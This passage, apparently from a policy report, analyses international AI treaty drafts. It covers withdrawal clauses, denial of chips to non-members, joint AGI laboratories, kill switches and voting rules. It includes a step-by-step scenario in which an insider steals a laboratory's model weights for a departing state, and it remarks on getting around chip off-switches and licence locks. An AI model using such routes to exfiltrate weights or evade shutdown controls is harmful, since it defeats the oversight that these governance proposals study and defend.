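A government can train above the limits without violating the treaty if it withdraws or never joins. The MIRI drafts are designed to discourage both choices, mainly by denying AI chips to every state outside the treaty.

### The exit clause in the MIRI drafts

Under Article XV of both MIRI drafts, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention use almost the same words, and each state judges for itself whether such events have occurred. The MIRI drafts require 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

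During those 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to an approved custodian, or permanently disable them. Other parties may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues write that they did not readily find duties this extensive in earlier withdrawal clauses. In their view, a state that leaves gives up its right to AI infrastructure.

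The clause removes most of the gain from leaving (G in the deterrence test) for a state that obeys it. A country with 100,000 H100s would surrender chips worth about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices and lose their economic benefits, so few governments would leave on those terms.

Even a state with a good reason to withdraw from the November draft would have to surrender its chips. If the United States concluded that China was cheating, as it concluded about Russia before leaving the INF treaty, it could withdraw only by giving up its own chips while China kept a secret data centre. Some agreements hold without a court because each side can threaten to resume racing, but a state that had to give up its chips could not use that threat. General treaty law also lets any party to a disarmament treaty suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others,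 though a state that simply wanted to race could invent a breach.

### A state that keeps its chips

Suppose a country with 100,000 H100s in declared data centres gives notice of withdrawal, lets the inspectors stay for almost a year, and then refuses to hand anything over. Article XV sets no timetable within the 12-month notice period, so the state would not have broken the treaty before that refusal. Once it locked the inspectors out, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

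A refusal during the notice period would be a breach, because the state remains a party until that period ends. Withdrawing would not cancel its responsibility for earlier breaches. But if the state refused in the last few days of the period, it could be outside the treaty before its five days to explain the refusal had run out. The remaining parties would have to choose between force and sanctions, which are slow.

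The November draft has a further gap if the United States or China withdraws. The council decides by consensus, and Article XV does not suspend the council seat of a state that gives notice, so the departing power could veto every proposed custodian for its chips. It would still have a duty to disable the chips, but only threats from the other power could make it comply.

A better clause would require the state to switch off its covered clusters on the day it gave notice of withdrawal and ship them out within, say, 60 days. Other governments would then learn almost immediately whether it meant to comply. But a government that later changed its mind would already have interrupted AI services at its hospitals and banks. And a state determined to race might not give proper notice, as North Korea showed.

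### North Korea leaves the NPT

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

In December 2002, during a dispute with the United States over a suspected uranium programme, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear site at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice ten years earlier.

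The IAEA's Board reported North Korea's case to the UN Security Council in February. The council met in April and took no action, largely because China objected. The other NPT members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb. The country has since tested five more, and outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads.

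MIRI's staff have drawn different lessons from North Korea. In a LessWrong post about states outside the agreement, MIRI calls the sanctions crippling and presents the case as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies such norms. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not stop the nuclear programme, which fits the record better. The sanctions may have discouraged other governments from leaving, but a single state that defied an AI treaty in the same way could defeat the treaty's purpose.

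Scher and colleagues also cite the 2006 sanctions resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The precedent is narrow because the Security Council relied on its powers under the UN Charter, which cover every country, and authorised sanctions rather than the unilateral force that Article XII allows.

Unlike the NPT, Article XV would have obliged North Korea to give up its reactor and spent fuel. But a government that had already expelled the inspectors would probably have ignored that duty too. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. A slow response would also be much more dangerous with AI. In the 45 months between North Korea's announcement and the sanctions, a state with 10,000 H100s could complete eleven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another.

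In 2009, the Security Council encouraged a remedy closer to Article XV, in which countries that export nuclear equipment reserve the right to take it back if the buyer ends its inspections agreement. Chip exporters could put the same condition in their contracts, or lease chips instead of selling them. The condition would apply widely because nearly every country imports its AI chips, but enforcing it would still require someone to take the chips from a government that refused to return them.

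### Three stronger barriers to exit

Scher and colleagues mention three measures that would make leaving harder but keep them out of the draft, which they say "sticks to minimal deterrence methods". All three would take the chips away without a council ruling or an air strike. In the deterrence test, the chance that the measure works (s) would replace pq, and L would be the value of the chips' ordinary work. L needs to be only 0.11G to deter withdrawal if s is 0.9, but as large as G if s is 0.5.

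**Mutual off-switches.** The United States and China would install switches in each other's covered clusters, and either could permanently shut down the other's. A departing power would lose its declared chips at once and could continue AI development only with hidden ones. However, a government that planned to leave would have a reason to use its own switch first, so that its rival lost its chips too. Any serious crisis would create a similar incentive. If war over Taiwan looked likely, each side might shut down the other's AI before losing its own. A hacker who obtained the codes could shut down both. A reversible switch would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it would also give the departing state's engineers time to find a way around it.

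Under a shared licensing scheme, factories would build locks into new AI chips, and the chips would run only while several states kept approving them. If a country left, the others would stop renewing its licences. With a 90-day licence, a state with 100,000 H100s could still complete seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP after its last renewal. To prevent even one such run, the licence would have to last less than 12 days.

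Licences that short would give the approving states constant power over everyone's AI. Suppose there are five such states, each with an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If all five must approve, a law-abiding country has a 23 per cent chance of losing the use of its chips that year. If any three are enough, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, but a departing state that is one of the five could keep its chips running with the approval of only two others.

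**Data centres in third countries.** States would place important AI infrastructure abroad, where the host country could confiscate or destroy it if they left the treaty. This needs no tamper-proof electronics. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 and could not simply take it back when the nuclear deal broke down, but it had kept centrifuges and used them to make more. A state with its own chip factories could also rebuild, though more slowly.

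The country hosting the chips would become the weak point, because it could keep them for its own project, give in to threats, or be too frightened to act. Belgium, where most of the Russian central bank assets frozen in the European Union are held, resisted a plan in 2025 to use them for Ukraine because it feared lawsuits and retaliation. A great power might also invade a small host to recover its chips. Few governments would run military AI on foreign soil in the first place.

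### Exit terms in the other proposals

Miotti's 2023 compute cap draft lets a state leave six months after it notifies the UN Secretary-General and explains which extraordinary events justify its decision. The state does not have to surrender any hardware, so a government could build a huge data centre while it was a member, declare it, give notice, wait six months and lawfully start a previously forbidden training run the next day. The other parties would have no agreed response.

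The draft also gives states little reason to join. It bans transferring AI systems above its upper threshold but not selling chips to non-parties. Under Article VII, members promise to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, so a country could hope for a share without accepting any limits. This removes one of the few rewards a treaty can offer for joining.

Scholefield and colleagues include no exit clause or rule on non-parties in their list of provisions for the Conditional Treaty. If negotiators added no exit clause, the general law of treaties would allow a state to withdraw only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it, and the state would have to give 12 months' notice. Scholefield and colleagues do specify that the United States and China must both join for the treaty to be effective. Of the incentives they review,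 they consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising.

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* has no exit or membership terms either, although the plan is meant to withstand rogue development by states.

### States that never join

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. Article I of the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website nevertheless allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In practice, members would enforce this by restricting sales. The international agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and normally refuse sales of chips or chip-making equipment to non-members.

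The September draft restricts more than AI hardware. Members would also need the agency's permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. If a country stayed out, its whole electronics industry could depend on permits from an agency in which the country had no vote.

MIRI's post on non-members adds bans on importing AI services developed outside the treaty, so that companies outside it could not undercut those that bear the costs of compliance. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would get technical help and funding for part of their costs. According to MIRI's summary of the November draft, members would not themselves have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

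A country without a chip industry would be better off joining, because outside the treaty it would lose its supply of chips and have little prospect of building superintelligence. The incentive is weaker for a country that already owns many chips. MIRI expects chips outside the coalition to wear out and become obsolete, but if 10 per cent failed each year, a country with 100,000 H100s would still have 59,000 after five years, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days. Denying such a country new chips would therefore not be enough, and MIRI considers it vital to bring the countries with the largest stocks into the agreement.

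Skilled researchers could also move to a non-member country, and MIRI worries that even a few leading ones could greatly strengthen a project there. The drafts forbid members to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and MIRI suggests that researchers who break the rules abroad should risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire.

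Chip denial depends on the United States, China and their main suppliers all being members. Under the middle-powers plan that eva b described, by contrast, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services, even if the non-members were superpowers. But American companies design most AI chips, so the coalition's strongest option against the United States would be to withhold chip-making machines and parts, such as those from ASML.

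### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and no country has ever withdrawn.

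Limits on trade with non-members become more effective as a treaty grows. Suppose that joining costs a country 2, and that losing access to the entire world market would cost it 5. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of the market, the tipping point is 40 per cent, above which staying out costs more than joining. The supply of AI chips is so concentrated that a treaty with the right few members would pass such a point immediately.

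The protocol also succeeded for reasons other than trade limits. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries meet their costs. Industry also found substitutes for the banned chemicals, so most countries gave up little by complying. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade limits can bring in states with a small G, but much weaker evidence that they can bring in a government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance, for which no substitute exists.

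The protocol also let members trade with a non-member that could show it was complying with the limits. A similar exception in an AI treaty would help with Taiwan, whose disputed statehood might keep it from joining. Unless the parties counted Taiwan as part of China, the September draft, read literally, would have its agency normally refuse to let the island's chip factories buy new machines.

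## Would a single joint laboratory make the limits easier to enforce?

Trade limits make it costly to stay outside a treaty. Several plans would also reward members with a share in a joint laboratory, a single international organisation allowed to do AI development forbidden to everyone else. Such a laboratory would make some violations easier to recognise and give members a benefit they could lose. It would also produce models that a member could steal.

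### What the MAGIC plan specifies

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most human work. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. Above a lower threshold, for which the paper gives no figure, developers would face audits and closer monitoring by their own governments.

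The laboratory would start with the largest existing models, which at the time meant GPT-4, and look for designs whose behaviour engineers could understand and limit. It would build more capable systems only after proving the current ones safe, and would stop if it could not. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

The plan contains little detail about inspections. Each member would order its cloud companies to block large training runs, and members would check one another's enforcement. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, this needs no new domestic monitoring because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. But such tracking would miss runs in a government's own data centre. In a footnote, they compare the checks between members to schemes in which inspectors may need to enter data centres, but the plan gives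 nobody a right of entry.

The only penalty for states is an export ban, under which members would stop selling AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules. The laboratory's own scientists would face stricter terms, including background checks, monitoring of their private lives, a ban on similar work after they leave, and possible imprisonment for revealing secrets.

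The plan has no voting rule, dispute procedure or exit clause, and does not specify who would inspect the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave out the legislation needed to enforce the ban. They suggest that many countries join the ban but that, for security reasons, few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to rely on the laboratory's own account of what it was building.

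### GUARD, the laboratory in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* proposes a similar laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do, with national-security-level protection, while a separate commission monitored compliance. GUARD would aim to build powerful AI that people can use as a tool, but not superintelligence.

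Members would limit the computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. A state that planned to exceed these limits would first have to smuggle in more chips, and Miotti expects that training a much larger model would still take years. If the limit were 1,000 H100s per data centre, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one data centre would take about three years. A state could link a hundred such data centres, but training over long distances is inefficient. Miotti also proposes that other countries sanction any state that tried it.

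The plan would also compare AI models with human remote workers. A model that outperformed them would count as having crossed a compute threshold, so the rule would cover a developer that had found a much more efficient training method.

In the interview, Miotti did not specify the sanctions or describe how GUARD's members would vote, settle disputes or leave. The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive the benefits, since many advances could also have harmful uses. Miotti agreed that a controllable AI system for biology could help someone design a pathogen, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments. The most powerful results would therefore be the hardest to share, which would weaken the reward for joining.

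### Does a monopoly help enforcement?

The first argument for a monopoly is that it would make violations easier to detect. If only one laboratory may train large models, any large run elsewhere is a violation, and an inspector would only need to know where it took place. Under a licensing system, the inspector would have to check whether the run had approval and kept to the approved plan.

A joint laboratory makes violations easier to recognise than licensing does, but no easier than a complete ban does. It also makes cheating somewhat easier to hide than a ban would, because factories would keep making advanced chips for the laboratory and researchers would keep learning to train large models. Violations would be harder to recognise if MAGIC became a network of up to nine laboratories, an option that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, because a large run in a country with one of these sites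 might be lawful.

Supporters also expect members to lose less by not racing, because members share in what the laboratory produces. In the payoff table for a training cap, where restraint scores 3, cheating 5 and mutual racing 1, restraint holds if states give the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Suppose the laboratory's benefits are worth 1 per round to each member. Restraint would then score 4, but cheating would score 6, because a secret violator would also receive the benefits until someone caught it. The required weight would fall from 0.5 to (6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or 0.4. It would fall to 0.25 if violators received none of the benefits.

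The benefits are more useful as a penalty, since the laboratory can withhold them from a violator. Unlike an embargo, this would cost the other members almost nothing, so they would be more likely to do it. If inspectors caught 80 per cent of violations and the laboratory cut off the violator in 90 per cent of those cases, the penalty would deter a state that valued the benefits at 39 per cent or more of its gain from cheating. The laboratory could withdraw access to a model, but not the formula for a medicine it had already shared.

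Countries with no leading AI company would give up little by joining the laboratory and might gain a lot. The United States, whose membership matters most, would give up its lead and share the results with everyone, so the benefits are least likely to persuade it.

A third argument is that a monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry. Miotti and Wasil write in *Taking control* (2023) that a global cap would let MAGIC do its research without being locked into a race. Girish Sastry and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that safety and security may be easier to ensure in one international institution than in many separate projects. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* adds that rivals have a reason to attack early because nobody can tell when AI will become militarily decisive, and that a shared programme under verifiable oversight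 would reduce the danger of such an attack.

These benefits depend on the cap holding everywhere else. If members suspected that a rival had a hidden project, they would press the laboratory to move faster. Members without access to its research might also fear the laboratory itself.

### A member leaves with a copy of the model

Suppose a joint laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a member state with 10,000 H100s decides to leave. At the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would need more than three years to train an equivalent model from scratch, so the state instead asks one of its citizens on the laboratory's staff to steal the laboratory's model.

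1. The employee copies the model. If it has a trillion parameters and takes up 2 terabytes, sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, so the employee would have to smuggle out a drive.
2. The state announces that it is leaving. A notice period makes little difference, because it already has the model.
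3. The state runs the model. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1 terabyte and fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored. All 10,000 chips could run 625 copies.
4. The state improves the model. Further training with a tenth of the original computation would take about four months.
5. The other members stop selling the state new chips, which is MAGIC's only penalty for states. The 10,000 chips that it already owns keep running.

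Any punishment would come after the state had the model, so at the rates of detection and punishment used above, the punishment would have to be about 1.39 times as large as the gain to deter the state.

The laboratory's methods could be even more valuable than the model. Suppose its researchers cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, while members ban such research elsewhere. After five years, the same capability would need 1/243 of the computation. A researcher who remembered the methods could help the state match the model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could complete in five days. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of this danger, and would vet research carefully before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

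They would also rely on contracts and criminal penalties to keep staff loyal. But if a researcher went home to work on a secret project, the government that wanted the secrets would protect them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that even 130,000 people can keep a secret. Yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others gave its bomb designs to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was a close copy.

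A closer precedent is Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied its centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor. Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme, and Khan later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A joint AI laboratory could exclude citizens of distrusted countries, but those countries would then have less reason to believe its reports.

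### The country that hosts the laboratory

The host country could take the laboratory's computers and models without smuggling anything. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore would be less likely than either country to use the laboratory to dominate others, but it would struggle to resist a great power that demanded control.

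Members that own part of a facility abroad may still be unable to use it. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, which enriched uranium in France, and lent about $1 billion for the project. France and Iran disputed the contract after Iran's 1979 revolution. France eventually repaid the loan, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for responding to theft of the model, threats of military action and attempts by insiders to seize power. It also recommends that one team estimate the risks and another manage them. The response plans would help honest managers act quickly, but they would not protect other members if the managers or the host government tried to seize power. To protect themselves, the other members need some control that the host cannot easily remove.

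### Later plans for shared control

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out such controls in unusual detail and includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite network. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for this model on the grounds that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, whereas the more usual models are military (the Manhattan Project) or scientific (the physics laboratory CERN).

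The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and oversight. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so a state could legally train very capable models by itself.

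A non-member that kept to the limit and did not attack members would count as "in good standing". It would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose these benefits and its AI-related trade. Withdrawing the sovereignty promise comes close to a threat of force.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Routine decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to Forethought, giving other countries a say in only a few decisions makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

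Enforcement is one of those few decisions and needs two-thirds of the votes. The other shareholders have at most 48 per cent, so they could never punish the United States against its will. Under the draft treaty's wording, however, the United States might be able to punish other countries alone. Companies may buy some of the remaining shares but cannot vote. If they bought all 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes left, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

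Forethought's proposal relies on technology to restrain the United States because votes cannot. Half the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model and give each founding country a part, and at least six of the nine countries would have to agree to unlock it. In the example above, an employee who stole one country's part could not use it.

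Splitting the model protects it less while it is running, because the chips then need the whole model in usable form. The country with the data centre could try to extract the model, or cut the link to the kill switches before anyone uses them. Forethought proposes the split only if it is technically feasible, and does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. Splitting the model also would not stop researchers from taking the methods home.

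The multi-sovereign deterrence plan spreads the power to stop dangerous work more widely. Its International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would monitor how members used the computing power in its facilities. A violator would first lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power, with heavier penalties requiring more votes.

Members could also act without the organisation's consent. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent could vote to switch off a facility, and in extreme cases a single state could bomb it. A similar vote could force the organisation to pause its own development.

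A low voting threshold makes a shutdown much more likely when governments are reluctant to support one. Suppose there are 20 members and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of supporting a justified shutdown. The shutdown would go ahead 87 per cent of the time if it needed six votes, but only 13 per cent of the time if it needed a majority of 11. Mistaken shutdowns would still be rare with the six-vote threshold if each member had only a 5 per cent chance of supporting one. However, the low threshold would also let six allies threaten to shut down everyone's AI to win a trade dispute.

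| Plan | What is forbidden elsewhere | Votes needed to punish a state | What members can do without that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Unspecified | Refuse to export chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Two-thirds | Use kill switches, if one founder is enough |
| Compute organisation | Research above a threshold still to be set | More for heavier penalties | Switch off facilities with about 30 per cent of members; bomb them as a last resort |

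The two later plans are better designed than MAGIC to handle a violation by a powerful member, because they don't depend entirely on that member's consent. But both assume that a great power would let foreign governments switch off AI systems on its territory.

Another recent proposal, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), would add a competitor by creating a joint project for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, and that European and other bridge powers could probably pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years. Keeping up after that would probably require much more investment.

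A third frontier developer would make a global cap harder to enforce, because one more group of governments would have a lead to protect. But it might help bring about a shared monopoly. Forethought lists threatening to build a rival project among the ways other democracies could persuade the United States to share control.

### Does one exemption defeat the cap?

In an online discussion of the 2023 compute cap draft, which does not contain an exemption for MAGIC, a critic argued against one. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, it isn't safe for MAGIC either, because an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international laboratory built it. The critic also thought people could accept a rule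 with no exceptions, but not one that let a supposedly more responsible group do the dangerous work.

The best reply is that the risk depends partly on how a developer works. A company in a race may train its next model before it understands the last one, whereas MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its current systems safe. A single laboratory would also build fewer systems. If ten developers each built a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one system. But a laboratory that built ten such systems in a row would run the same 40 per cent risk, so the reduction in risk depends on its willingness to stop.

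That would be difficult in practice, because no current test can prove an advanced model safe and the members would be waiting for the benefits. Starting at the level of existing models would also be less cautious now than in 2023, when the best model was GPT-4, because today's models are far more capable.

Some plans therefore limit the laboratory too. Bilge's treaty, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, sets an upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would bind even its joint laboratory. The ban on extreme-risk AI in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would also bind a joint laboratory. A compute limit is easier to enforce than a ban based on risk, because inspectors could check the laboratory's chips without having to judge its claims about safety.

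The critic's objection applies most strongly to Forethought's project, which would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project pause. But the United States could probably block a pause under the project's voting rules. The compute organisation's rule, which lets a minority of members force a pause, would be a stronger safeguard because the most powerful member could not block one alone.
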